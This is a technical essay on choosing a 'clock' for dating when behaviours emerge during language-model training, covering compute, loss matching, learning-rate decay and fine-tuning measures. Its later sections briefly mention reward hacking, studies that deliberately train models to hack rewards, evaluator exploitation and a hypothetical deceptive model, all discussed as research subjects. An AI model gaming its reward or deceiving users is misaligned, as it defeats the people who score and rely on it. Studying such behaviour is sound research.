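A developer can try to predict how a large model will turn out by training a small model to the end or by stopping the large one early. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches for predicting which passages the finished 12-billion-parameter Pythia model would have memorised, which matters when the training text contains personal details. They gave each model 32 tokens from a training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if the model reproduced the next 32 exactly.

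Precision and recall measure how good a forecast is. Precision is the share of the passages memorised by the lower-compute model that the finished model also memorised. Recall is the share of the finished model's memorised passages that the lower-compute model had already memorised. Recall matters more because a missed passage may be a privacy leak. The table below uses the 6ND rule to estimate compute.

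| Forecaster | Cost, as a share of the 12B run | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished 70M model | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| Finished 1.4B model | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| 12B model, early checkpoint | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| Finished 2.8B model | 23% | 0.909 | 0.658 |
| 12B model, later checkpoint | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| Finished 6.9B model | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |

For the same compute, a fully trained smaller model gives better recall than a partly trained checkpoint of the larger one. The comparison isn't quite even, because a checkpoint can't have memorised text it hasn't been trained on. For the correlations between checkpoints, the researchers used only the first 23 million sequences, which every checkpoint had been trained on. An earlier draft reported much higher recall for the checkpoints, but the researchers traced that to an error in their code.

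Neither approach can rule out a leak. The large model memorises almost everything the small one does, but it may also memorise passages that the small one doesn't.

When Biderman and colleagues plotted recall against compute for many model sizes and checkpoints, the best size depended on the amount of compute. Larger models did better below about 1% of the full run's compute. Size made no difference between about 1% and 10%, and above that the smallest model trained with that much compute did best. Loss follows the reverse pattern, so Xia and colleagues' finding that smaller OPT models mostly do better at equal compute may not hold for other behaviours.

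### When loss curves coincide

Measuring progress by share of the planned run means treating a model halfway through a short run as equivalent to one halfway through a long run. The best evidence for this measure is about loss.

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters, some to predict the pixels of small greyscale images and others to predict the text of chess games. Each model trained for the compute-optimal number of tokens for its size. The researchers subtracted the irreducible loss from each loss curve, divided the remainder by its final value, and plotted the result against the share of the run completed. The curves for all sizes fell on top of one another, which the researchers call collapse.

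The loss law explains why. Let t be tokens and p parameters, and choose units so that the constants in front of the powers disappear:

L = L0 + t^−μ + p^−ν.

First find the best length for a run. Compute is c = 6tp, so for a fixed budget t = c/(6p), and a larger model gets proportionally fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where a small change in p makes no difference:

μt^−μ = νp^−ν.

Write r for ν/μ and t* for the best length. Then

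t*^−μ = r p^−ν.

Now look at the model when it has completed a share x of the run, so that t = xt*. Its reducible loss is

x^−μ t*^−μ + p^−ν = (r x^−μ + 1) p^−ν.

At the end of the run, x is 1 and the reducible loss is (r + 1)p^−ν. Dividing one by the other gives the normalised curve:

ℓ(x) = (r x^−μ + 1)/(r + 1).

The model size p cancels, so every model follows the same curve. For example, if μ and ν are both 1/3, every model has 1.5 times its final reducible loss when it is an eighth of the way through its planned run.

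The cancellation works because the shortage of text and the shortage of parameters stay in the same proportion at every size. Suppose the developer instead plans T tokens for a model of size p, and write q for T^−μ/p^−ν, the ratio of the two shortages at the end of the run. The curve becomes

ℓ(x) = (q x^−μ + 1)/(q + 1).

If q is the same for every model, the curves still coincide, even if a developer trains every model for three times its optimal length. If the token budget grows too fast with model size, q shrinks as models get larger. Larger models then make more of their progress early, so their curves fall below the smaller models' curves. Qiu and colleagues tested this on chess, where the optimal number of tokens grows as p^1.02. When they used p^1.2, the curves separated, although final losses were only slightly worse than the best possible.

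Pythia trains every model on the same 300 billion tokens, so equal shares of the run should mark quite different stages of learning, and the curves shouldn't coincide. With the constants used earlier, q is 0.15 for the 70-million-parameter model and 0.88 for the 12-billion-parameter one. A tenth of the way through the run, the small model's reducible loss should be 17% above its final value and the large model's 62% above.

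The mismatch is also large for the 0.9B and 375B K2-Horizon models. The 0.9B model trained on about 5,600 tokens per parameter, and the 375B model trained on about 40, or roughly 640 per active parameter.

### Tests on language-model families

Qiu and colleagues called for tests at larger scale, and Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, ran one on models trained on text. In their experiments, loss curves coincided across sizes when three things matched: the learning-rate schedule, the number of tokens per parameter, and a quantity they call the AdamW timescale,

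τ = B/(ηλD).

Here B is the batch size in tokens, η the learning rate, λ the weight decay and D the length of the run in tokens. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update, so the effect of old updates fades. The timescale is roughly the share of the run over which an update's effect lasts.

Meta's Llama 2 models differ in tokens per parameter and in timescale, and their curves don't coincide. Bergsma and colleagues trained a family of models called Celerity, with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters, and matched all three quantities across sizes. At 80 tokens per parameter, the curves coincided closely. At 20, they differed a little at the start, which the researchers attribute to warmups taking up different shares of the run. At 234, the larger models' curves diverged late in training, but only on the training text. Their held-out loss stayed where the researchers had projected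 it, so held-out loss is the better measure for repeating the test.

Even a perfect collapse of the loss curves doesn't show that behaviours appear at the same fraction of each run. Neither group recorded when any behaviour appeared, and the loss averages over everything a model predicts. At 20 tokens per parameter, the smallest Celerity model trains on 6 billion tokens and the largest on 78 billion. If an ability needs 2 billion tokens at either size, as induction heads roughly did in Pythia, it will appear a third of the way through the small run and less than 3% of the way through the large one. The normalised loss curves could still coincide almost everywhere.

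*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) gives a more detailed example of what an average can hide. A model can use words a given distance back only after training on a threshold amount of data, which differs for each distance. The loss curves for different distances coincide only after the researchers rescale each curve by its own threshold.

Papers sometimes report when a behaviour appears as a share of the run, even though the data can't show that this measure is better than another. *Pythia* describes a change 45% of the way through training, after which models with at least 2.8 billion parameters did better on arithmetic and factual questions whose terms were common in the training text. For every model in that family, 45% of the run is also 65,000 updates and 136 billion tokens.

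Share of the planned run can matter only through settings that the developer fits to the plan, such as the learning-rate schedule or a late change in the data mixture. If two identical runs use the same constant learning rate and the same text, they produce the same model at a trillion tokens, even if one developer plans to stop at two trillion and the other at twenty trillion.

### Unfinished checkpoints

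Most developers lower the learning rate as training goes on. High rates let the model move quickly but leave the weights jittering from the noise in each batch. Qiu and colleagues approximate the expected loss late in training as

loss ≈ F + (η/4) Tr Σ,

where F is the loss that noise-free training would reach, η is the current learning rate and Tr Σ measures the noise in the updates. As η falls towards zero, the second term disappears and the loss drops. They found that, at a given share of the run, the noise was about the same fraction of the reducible loss at every model size. The schedule therefore bends all the curves in the same way, which is why they still coincide when the rate decays.

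A checkpoint from the middle of a run with a decaying learning rate is usually worse than a finished model trained on the same number of tokens. A common schedule lowers the learning rate along a cosine curve, typically to a tenth of its peak at the planned end. In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024), Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues compared cosine schedules of different lengths and found that, at any given number of updates, the best model was always the one whose schedule ended there. A model halfway through a run planned for 100 billion tokens will therefore usually be worse than one whose run was planned to end at 50 billion.

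In *IMU-1* (2026), a small model had a training loss of 3.188 at a constant learning rate and 3.125 when the rate decayed over the last 20% of the run. Decaying over the last 10% gave 3.234, worse than no decay, so noise may account for part of these differences.

Even a loss gap of 0.06 would shift the clock substantially. With the loss-law constants used earlier, a 1-billion-parameter model whose loss is 0.06 higher at 100 billion tokens matches a finished model of the same size trained on just under 50 billion.

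Hägele and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and found that some benchmark scores rose when the decay began, while others didn't. A behaviour that rises with the decay will seem to arise late in every run, whatever the size of the model or the number of tokens. If two developers both start the decay at 80% of the run, the behaviour will appear at the same share of both runs, but only because the developers chose the same schedule. Developers often switch to higher-quality text when the decay starts, which makes it even harder to tell what caused the rise.

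Checkpoints from unfinished runs are good enough for some purposes. Choshen and colleagues used them to fit scaling laws, and could generally estimate a model's final loss from about a third of the way through its run. Pearce and Song found that learning-rate decay made little difference to how the best model size grows with compute in their tiny models. An error that affects every run similarly may preserve a trend or an order while shifting all the measured times.

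### Decay branches

A constant learning rate followed by a short decay solves much of the problem. The rate rises during warmup, stays at its peak for most of the run, and then falls to zero. Hägele and colleagues found that a decay over the last 20% of the run matched a well-tuned cosine schedule in a 210-million-parameter model at several run lengths. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the two schedules gave average benchmark scores of 46.2 and 46.3. The decay can take a smaller share of longer runs, and 5% was nearly enough for a run of 20 billion tokens.

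Because the rate is constant until the decay, a developer can make a finished model from any checkpoint along the way. The steps are:

1. Copy the checkpoint and leave the main run as it is.
2. Continue training the copy while lowering its learning rate to zero.
3. Test the copy for the behaviour.
4. Record the result at the total number of tokens the copy has seen, including those in the branch.

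The LLM-jp team did this for both of its models, partly to compare checkpoints at different token counts and partly because its final token budget might change. In the first phase, the decay lasted 100,000 updates for the dense model and 50,000 for the mixture-of-experts model. The mixture-of-experts model's batches were twice as large, so a branch of either model used about 210 billion tokens, 3% of the phase.

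Branches take a lot of compute when a researcher wants a whole trajectory. If a run has 20 evenly spaced checkpoints and each gets a branch a tenth as long as the training before it, the branches together add about as many tokens as the original run. It makes sense to test the undecayed checkpoints first and then add branches around the point where the behaviour seems to arise.

*Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) supports using undecayed checkpoints for this first pass. In a 100-million-parameter model, decay mostly preserved the ranking of warmup lengths by loss. The exceptions were at high learning rates and in branches that started partway through the run, where decay favoured longer warmups. The experiment ranked settings for a single model by loss, so it doesn't show that decay would preserve the order of behaviours equally well.

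Averaging the weights of neighbouring checkpoints can substitute for a decay, because it cancels some of the jitter without further training. Hägele and colleagues found that it improved models trained at a constant rate but didn't fully match a decay. It worked better in a cosine run, where the averaged models came close to those from shorter runs that had finished. *WSM* (2025) proposes merging checkpoints in place of decay. But Hägele and colleagues got their best results by averaging over at most 256 million tokens of training. Pythia's regular checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart, so for most public runs only the developer could have saved checkpoints close enough together.

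## Matched loss

Researchers who use pretraining loss as the clock argue that models should be compared by what they have learned, whether through more parameters or more training data. A small model trained on a lot of text can predict text as well as a large one trained on less, and two models that predict text equally well should complete the same prompts equally well. Models trained with equal compute may not perform equally well, as the earlier comparison of three Pythia models illustrated.

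Part of this argument is exact. A model's average loss on some kind of text is the sum of two quantities:

loss = H + KL.

H is the entropy of the text, the loss that even a perfect model would have. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is zero only if they match. Two models at the lowest possible loss therefore give the same probabilities to the same text, and respond in the same way to any prompt of that kind. Above the minimum, two models with equal loss are equally far from the true probabilities but may be wrong about different things, and it takes experiments to find out how often that happens.

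### Three models on one curve

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues trained three models from scratch, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. The two smaller models trained on 3 trillion tokens and the largest on 2.5 trillion. All three shared a tokeniser, nearly all design choices, and a training mixture of four parts English to one part Chinese. The researchers tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens on six kinds of task in each language.

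The table gives the correlation between score and training loss across the pooled checkpoints of all three models. A value of −1 would mean the points lie exactly on a downward-sloping line.

| Kind of task | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions | −0.994 | −0.982 |
| Choosing what happens next in an everyday scene | −0.994 | −0.985 |
| Questions about a given passage | −0.963 | −0.993 |
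| Working out what a pronoun refers to | −0.988 | −0.972 |
| School and professional exams | −0.903 | −0.884 |
| Mathematical word problems | −0.874 | −0.829 |

The three models' points fell on a single curve for each task when plotted against loss, but on separate curves for most tasks when plotted against compute. These plots are better evidence that loss is the right clock than high correlations, which alone would not establish it. Scores rise and loss falls in every run, so three slightly separate curves could produce similar correlations.

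The correlations for exams and word problems are weaker because those scores stayed at chance for a long time and then climbed. On all four tests, in both languages and at all three sizes, the climb began when the loss fell to about 2.2, a perplexity of 9. The reading test also uses multiple-choice exam questions, but its scores improved from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that this is because it is easier.

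Accuracy can make gradual improvement look like a sudden threshold, so the researchers scored the exams in two other ways. The probability of the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached about 2.2. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, improved earlier. But on every question, a model that gives each of the four options 25% scores 0.75, while one that always gives the same letter 100% averages 1.5. Moving from 1.5 to 0.75 therefore takes no knowledge of the subject, and the models did no better than 0.75 until they passed the threshold.

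Loss is higher at checkpoints taken before the learning rate has decayed, so Du and colleagues trained 28 more models, each with its own full learning-rate schedule. These models had 300 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens. They largely fell on shared curves too. But none of them did clearly better than chance on the exams or word problems, so the evidence for a common threshold at a loss of 2.2 comes from only three runs.

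The researchers also checked two model families they hadn't trained. They measured the loss of Pythia checkpoints on the Pile, and the different sizes followed the same curve on all six tasks. They couldn't use Pythia to test the threshold, because even its largest model scores no better than chance on the hard exams. For LLaMA, Meta's models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, they read losses and scores off Meta's published plots. Most points again fell on one curve per task, except those from the first tenth of the 65-billion-parameter model's training, when it scored worse than smaller models with the same loss.

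Du and colleagues suggest that Meta may have smoothed its curves, which would distort the earliest points most. This explanation works only if Meta smoothed the scores. Smoothing makes a curve lag, so a smoothed loss would be higher than the model's actual loss, and the scores would seem better for that loss, not worse. The exception matters because a researcher who matches a small open run to a frontier run will often compare a small model late in training with a large one near the start.

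### Skills that need parameters and skills that need text

None of those 12 tasks involves programming. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) compared programming with factual knowledge in models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters. At each of nine compute budgets, the researchers looked for the model size with the lowest loss on the correct answers. The best models for factual questions were larger and trained on less text than the best models for code. The researchers used code as a stand-in for reasoning, so other kinds of reasoning may behave differently.

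The training mixture explains part of the difference. About 58% of the documents were rich in facts and 20% contained code. When the researchers raised the share of code, the best model size for code went up. But even when each skill had the same share of relevant text, factual questions needed more parameters than code, perhaps because facts are harder to compress. The researchers had enough compute to run this check only at the smallest budget, 6 × 10^18 FLOP.

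The loss law shows what such differences do to a loss clock. Write P for the law's parameter term and T for its text term, so that the average loss is E + P + T. Suppose that the loss on one skill gives the two shortages different weights:

skill loss = e + aP + bT.

Two models with the same average loss have the same P + T, so their skill losses differ by

(a − b)(P₁ − P₂).

This is zero only if a = b or the two models are equally short of parameters. For factual knowledge, which benefits more from parameters, a > b, while for code, b > a.

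The effect can be large when the models are at very different stages. In the earlier comparison at equal compute, two Pythia models had almost the same predicted loss. P and T were 0.90 and 0.13 for the 70-million-parameter model, and 0.15 and 0.87 for the 12-billion-parameter model. For a skill with made-up weights of a = 1.2 and b = 0.8, the avoidable loss is 1.18 for the small model and 0.88 for the large one. For a second skill with the weights swapped, it is 0.88 and 1.16. At the same reading on the loss clock, the large model would be well ahead on the first skill and well behind on the second.

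The shared curves that Du and colleagues found suggest that a and b were close for their tasks, at least over a 21-fold range of model size. Nobody has estimated these weights for deception, flattery or refusal. A researcher with several open models of different sizes could estimate them by fitting the same two terms to the skill's loss and the average loss.

### Larger models at the lowest possible loss

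An older objection is that larger models are better even at the same loss. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, tested this with artificial text, for which they could calculate the true probabilities and so the lowest possible loss. One dataset came from a random grammar, another from a chain of hidden states that each emit tokens, and a third from an OPT model restricted to its 2,000 most frequent tokens. They trained models of various sizes to fill in masked tokens until the loss stopped falling, close to the minimum.

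They then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity to identify, for example, the grammatical category underlying part of a sentence. Among models with nearly the same loss, the classifier did better on larger models than on smaller ones, by 6.9 percentage points on the grammar, 4.5 on the hidden states and 2.0 on the OPT text.

Models of the same size can also differ on later tasks when their losses nearly match. The researchers trained one 235-million-parameter model normally and another with an extra objective meant to make it worse at later tasks. Their losses were 3.204 and 3.206, but on one grammar task a classifier was 89.9% accurate with the normal model and 83.1% accurate with the other. A classifier given the true probabilities, which have the lowest possible loss, was only 71.2% accurate.

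Liu, Xie and colleagues explain this by the shape of the loss around the final weights. The noise in each update pushes a model towards flat regions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. Larger models have flatter regions available, and in their experiments the classifier performed better with flatter models.

This is consistent with the exact part of the argument for loss. Models at the minimum give the same probabilities, though they differ in the internal activity that produces them. Prompting such a model would not reveal the difference, but further training might. Du and colleagues reply similarly that they prompt their models without training them further, and that the effect is strongest at the lowest possible loss, which current language models are far from reaching.

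This reply is good but incomplete. Liu, Xie and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models were better than smaller models with similar perplexity at learning from examples in the prompt, which requires no further training. Many alignment-relevant behaviours also arise in training after pretraining, where differences in internal activity could matter.

Real models offer a more direct test. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) took intermediate checkpoints of the open models OpenLLaMA 3B, 7B and 13B and trained each one further on specific tasks. On MMLU (exam questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), checkpoints with the same pretraining loss did about equally well after this fine-tuning, regardless of model size. Any advantage of larger models that only fine-tuning brings out was too small to see here, but the largest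 model was only about four times the size of the smallest.

### How fine-tuning moves the threshold

Snell and colleagues also found that the loss at which an ability appears depends on how the model is adapted to the task. Fine-tuned checkpoints rose above chance at a higher loss, and so earlier in pretraining, than checkpoints given only a few examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning on more data raised that loss further.

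They describe each curve as flat up to a bend and then rising in a straight line:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B.

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score at chance, A is the slope, and E is the loss at which the ability appears. (E and A have other meanings in the loss law.) They then model how E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, n:

E(n) = k (log n)^α + C.

Fitting this to small models and then reducing n to the few examples in a prompt predicts the loss at which the ability will appear without fine-tuning. The method predicted this threshold to within 0.1 units of loss on four tests. In some cases it used only models trained with a quarter of the compute needed to reach the threshold.

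An error of 0.1 in loss can shift the event's estimated timing by a factor of about five in tokens. With the loss-law constants used earlier, a 10-billion-parameter model reaches a loss of 2.2 after about 70 billion tokens and 2.1 after about 360 billion.

Researchers who report that a behaviour appears "at a loss of 2.2" need to state how they tested for it. For dangerous abilities, the loss at which prompting first reveals the ability may be the wrong threshold to quote, because someone with the weights and a few hundred examples may be able to bring it out in an earlier checkpoint by fine-tuning.

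### The training text matters more than the architecture

All these comparisons kept the training text the same within a family. To see what happens when it changes, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, gathered more than 6,000 checkpoints. They trained transformers in the style of Llama and Mamba models, which replace attention with a running internal state, on several collections of text, and added public models. For each combination they plotted the loss on general text against the loss on the correct answers to common tests. The curves had the form

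L_task = K (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_task,

where the two E terms are the lowest losses the model could reach on each kind of text, and K and κ are fitted constants.

Changing the training text moved the curve a lot. Changing the tokeniser or architecture moved it a little, and changing the model size, context length or optimiser settings hardly moved it. Even removing duplicate documents from the Pile produced a slightly different curve, so researchers should not mix the two versions of Pythia when they match by loss.

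Two of the Mamba models show the problem. Each has 421 million parameters and had been trained on about 8 billion tokens, one from a version of the Pile without copyrighted works and the other from C4, a collection of web pages.

| Loss measured on | Model trained on the Pile | Model trained on C4 |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages | 3.32 | 3.31 |
| The Pile | 2.75 | 4.13 |
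| C4 | 3.70 | 3.17 |
| Correct answers to MMLU | 4.51 | 5.04 |
| Correct answers to HellaSwag, about everyday scenes | 3.23 | 2.94 |

The two models are at the same point on the loss clock when loss is measured on the educational pages, which neither trained on. Yet the first is clearly better on exam answers and the second on everyday scenes. Shin and colleagues similarly found that perplexity didn't reliably rank models trained on different corpora.

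The claim that architecture matters little needs some qualification. A Llama model and a Mamba model trained on FineWeb-Edu both had a loss of 2.90 on that text, but on the answers to an elementary science test, the Llama model's loss was 5.73 and the Mamba model's was 5.27. The study also measures loss on answers rather than accuracy. One Mamba model followed the fitted curve on a harder science test without ever scoring above chance, so a good fit doesn't show that two models can do the same things.

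The shape of a network can also affect how training loss relates to test scores. Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, compared two 3-billion-parameter transformers trained on the same 250 billion tokens, one four times as deep and half as wide as the other. The wide model had a significantly lower training loss, but the two models' average scores on 14 tests were practically equal (52.2 for the wide model and 52.3 for the deep one). The deep model did better on GSM8K (38.1 to 35.3) and MMLU (52.9 to 51.5), while the wide one did better on several common-sense tests.

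In another pair, the model with a new arrangement of layers had a slightly higher training loss than the standard one but a better average score, 50.5 to 49.5. Chen and Wei conclude that developers of very deep models need to test abilities during pretraining rather than rely on loss. The differences are small and could partly reflect chance or, in the first pair, different learning rates. Still, a lower loss does not guarantee a higher score on any particular task, even when two models were trained on the same text.

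Loss is therefore a better clock for comparing model sizes within a family than for comparing models from different developers. Without knowing the training data, an outsider can't tell which curve a frontier model is on, even if its loss is public.

### Reading the loss clock

Tokenisers cause the simplest errors. When a small vocabulary splits a document into more tokens, each is easier to predict on average, so the loss per token looks lower although the model may predict the document no better. The usual remedy is to divide the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which no tokeniser can change:

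bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (ln 2 × number of bytes).

Dividing the loss by ln 2, about 0.693, converts it from nats to bits, and dividing again by the tokeniser's average bytes per token gives bits per byte. For example, a model with a loss of 2.2 and an average of 4 bytes per token scores 0.79 bits per byte, while one with a loss of 2.4 and an average of 4.5 scores 0.77. The second model is slightly better despite its higher loss per token. The 0.9B and 375B K2-Horizon models would need this conversion.

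Even when measured in bits per byte, loss depends on the choice of validation text. Roberts and colleagues measured losses on three public collections, two of web pages and one of code, while varying the training mixture. More code in training raised the loss on both web collections and lowered it on the code collection. None of the three collections represented a balance of skills. The choice of collection changed the estimated best model size by more than 30% at the smallest budget and by more than 10% at the three largest.

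A researcher should therefore match models on at least two different collections of validation text and report both results. If the emergence times agree when models are matched on one collection but not on the other, the claim depends on the choice of text. The text should also be absent from both models' training data, since a model that has memorised part of it will seem further along than it is.

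The floor under a small model's loss causes a different problem. The smallest model that can ever get down to a loss of L* has

N = (A / (L* − E))^(1/α)

parameters, and it would need unlimited text. With the constants used earlier and a target of 2.2, that is about 800 million. (The constants come from other text than the 2.2 threshold that Du and colleagues found, so this only illustrates the scale of the problem.) A 1-billion-parameter model could reach the target, but only after about 22 trillion tokens, compared with 70 billion for a model ten times larger.

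Matching by loss is also unreliable near the small model's floor, where a small error in the loss greatly changes the matched token count. If the evaluator measures a target of 2.20 but the true value is 2.21, the 1-billion-parameter model reaches the true target after 9 trillion tokens, less than half as many as it needs for 2.20. Small differences in validation text or learning-rate schedule could have the same effect. It is safer to match models where both losses are still falling at a reasonable rate, and to list behaviours that appear only at losses below the small model's floor as having no match.

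Matching by loss becomes circular when the behaviour being studied helps lower the loss. Suppose that copying from earlier text helps with 10% of tokens and lowers the loss on those tokens by 1. Learning to copy then lowers the average loss by 0.1, so the event that the researcher wants to date also moves the model along the clock. If models of all sizes learn to copy at the same loss, some of that agreement results from using loss as the clock.

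To reduce this effect, the evaluator can exclude the relevant tokens from the loss used as the clock. For copying, that could mean measuring loss only on tokens that don't continue a repeated sequence. If the emergence times still match, the agreement is more informative.

Rare behaviours have the opposite problem. If a behaviour affects one token in 100,000 and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens by 2, the average loss falls by 0.00002, far too little to notice. Matching the average loss is then not circular, but it also doesn't ensure that the models match on the behaviour, as with the text that Xia and colleagues built to separate small models from large ones.

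### Loss on the task itself

One response is to replace the average loss with the loss on text close to the behaviour. Many forecasters already do this by measuring a model's loss on the correct answers to a test. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that such task-specific measures follow smooth curves even where pretraining loss is no longer informative about the task. It tests forecasts that use checkpoints from the first 80,000 updates to predict accuracy after 1.4 million updates, at about 18 times the compute.

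Task loss is useful for forecasting but makes an odd clock. The probability that a model gives an exact answer is e^(−loss on that answer), so measuring time by this loss comes close to dating the behaviour by the behaviour itself, and events would line up across models almost by definition. Loss on text that is related to the test but separate from it is a better clock. To date refusals, for instance, a researcher could measure loss on ordinary stories and letters in which people turn down requests, and use the refusal test only to identify the event.

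Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that forecasters can do without loss altogether. The common method first predicts a loss from compute and then an accuracy from the loss. They fit accuracy to compute directly:

−ln Q = A / C^α.

Q is accuracy, rescaled for multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero, and A and α are constants for each test. The study covers 130 experiments on models of up to 17 billion parameters. The researchers fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0%, compared with 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-stage method. The two-stage method often fitted the smaller runs well, but errors in the predicted loss grew when converted into accuracy.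 In a separate tally of all twelve tests, the direct law's average error was 4.7%.

These results don't make compute a better clock than loss. The main law covers finished models that all trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Under that rule, C = 6N × 20N = 120N², so the compute determines the number of parameters, the number of tokens and, within one family, the loss. Any of them would line up the models. When Krajewski and colleagues varied the number of tokens per parameter, they needed a law with separate terms for parameters and tokens,

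−ln Q = A/N^α + B/D^β,

and compute alone no longer fixed the accuracy. The average error on larger or longer runs was then 6.4%.

Their criticism of loss also applies only when someone has to predict the loss. A researcher who can measure it for both runs skips the prediction step, where the errors start. An outsider would usually have to estimate a frontier run's loss from a guess at its compute.

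Predicting accuracy from compute depends on the training text just as matched loss does. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on C4, accuracy on eight general tests still rose smoothly with compute, but the models did no better than chance on mathematics and code.

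## Clocks for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A pretrained model continues text, so developers train it further, usually in stages, to turn it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers to instructions. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a program or another model gives each one a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded answers more likely.

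Many alignment-relevant behaviours develop in these stages, including refusals, flattery and reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring). The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how a model that has learned one such exploit may come to exploit evaluators more generally as training continues.

The pretraining clocks barely advance during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can change a model's behaviour after trillions of tokens of pretraining. Reinforcement learning uses more compute, but often still a small share of the total. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, so that whole stage falls in the last 4% of a clock based on total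 compute. Models trained on the same number of tokens during reinforcement learning also see different text, because each trains on its own answers.

A clock based on pretraining loss can even run backwards, because fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are meant to move a model's probabilities away from those of ordinary text. For example, a model that learns to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions may give less probability to web pages that contain them, so its loss on those pages rises as its refusals improve.

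### What the alternatives hold equal

| Clock | What it holds equal | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | the number of changes to the weights | the size of each change |
| Episodes (scored attempts at a task) | the amount of practice | how much the model learns from each attempt |
| Reinforcement-learning compute | the resources spent | the number of attempts and updates those resources buy |
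| Reward attained | success as the scorer measures it | how the model earns the reward |
| KL divergence from the starting model | how far the model's answers have moved | the direction in which they moved |

The number of updates is a poor clock for comparing models of different sizes because developers often give larger models lower learning rates. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), for example, deliberately taught models to hack rewards. It trained models with 7 to 20 billion parameters for 5 epochs (passes through the data) at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, and models with 70 billion parameters for 10 epochs at half that rate or less. After the same number of updates, the larger models would probably have changed less.

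A rough correction is to add up the learning rates of all the updates so far. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), which tests a way of preventing misalignment during fine-tuning, uses similar reasoning to make two schedules comparable. One fell linearly from 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ to zero over an epoch, averaging 3.75 × 10⁻⁵, and the other stayed at that average throughout.

Episodes have a different weakness. Many methods have the model answer each question several times, then reinforce the answers that did better than the group's average. If the answers are all right or all wrong, none beats the average, so there is nothing to reinforce. A small model that always fails and a large one that always succeeds can both go through thousands of episodes and learn nothing.

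### KL divergence from the starting model

The earlier discussion of matched loss used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare a model with the true probabilities of text. Here it compares the trained model with the model from which training began:

KL = Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y)).

The sum runs over all possible answers y to a prompt, p(y) is the trained model's probability of giving that answer, and q(y) is the starting model's. In practice, researchers take a fixed set of prompts, sample answers from the trained model, and average the logarithm of p(y)/q(y).

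Suppose a model can only refuse or comply. It refuses half the time at first and 90% of the time after training. Then

KL = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37.

A second model goes from refusing 10% of the time to refusing 50%:

KL = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.80 − 0.29 = 0.51.

Refusals rose by 40 percentage points in both models, but the second has a higher KL reading because its initial refusal rate was further from 50%. Models that start with different refusal rates can therefore have different KL readings after the same percentage-point change.

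KL can rise only slightly when a rare behaviour becomes much more common. If a model goes from deceiving users in 0.1% of conversations to 5%, and nothing else changes, KL rises by just 0.15. KL also depends on answer length, because the KL of a whole answer adds up the changes at each token. A model that writes long answers can therefore have a high KL even if each token's probabilities have changed only slightly.

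### Gold reward and the square root of KL

KL became a common yardstick through research on over-optimisation, the harm done by training too long against an imperfect measure of quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied reward models, networks that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the "gold" reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of the labels. They then optimised GPT-3 models against a proxy and measured how the gold reward changed.

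They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In both cases the gold reward rose and later fell while the proxy reward kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of KL, they fitted

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For reinforcement learning, α could stay the same for every size of proxy while β changed smoothly. Setting the slope of the second formula to zero puts the peak at

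d = e^(α/β − 1).

Training past this peak makes the answers worse by the gold standard, so the peak is relevant to alignment, and researchers can measure when it occurs.

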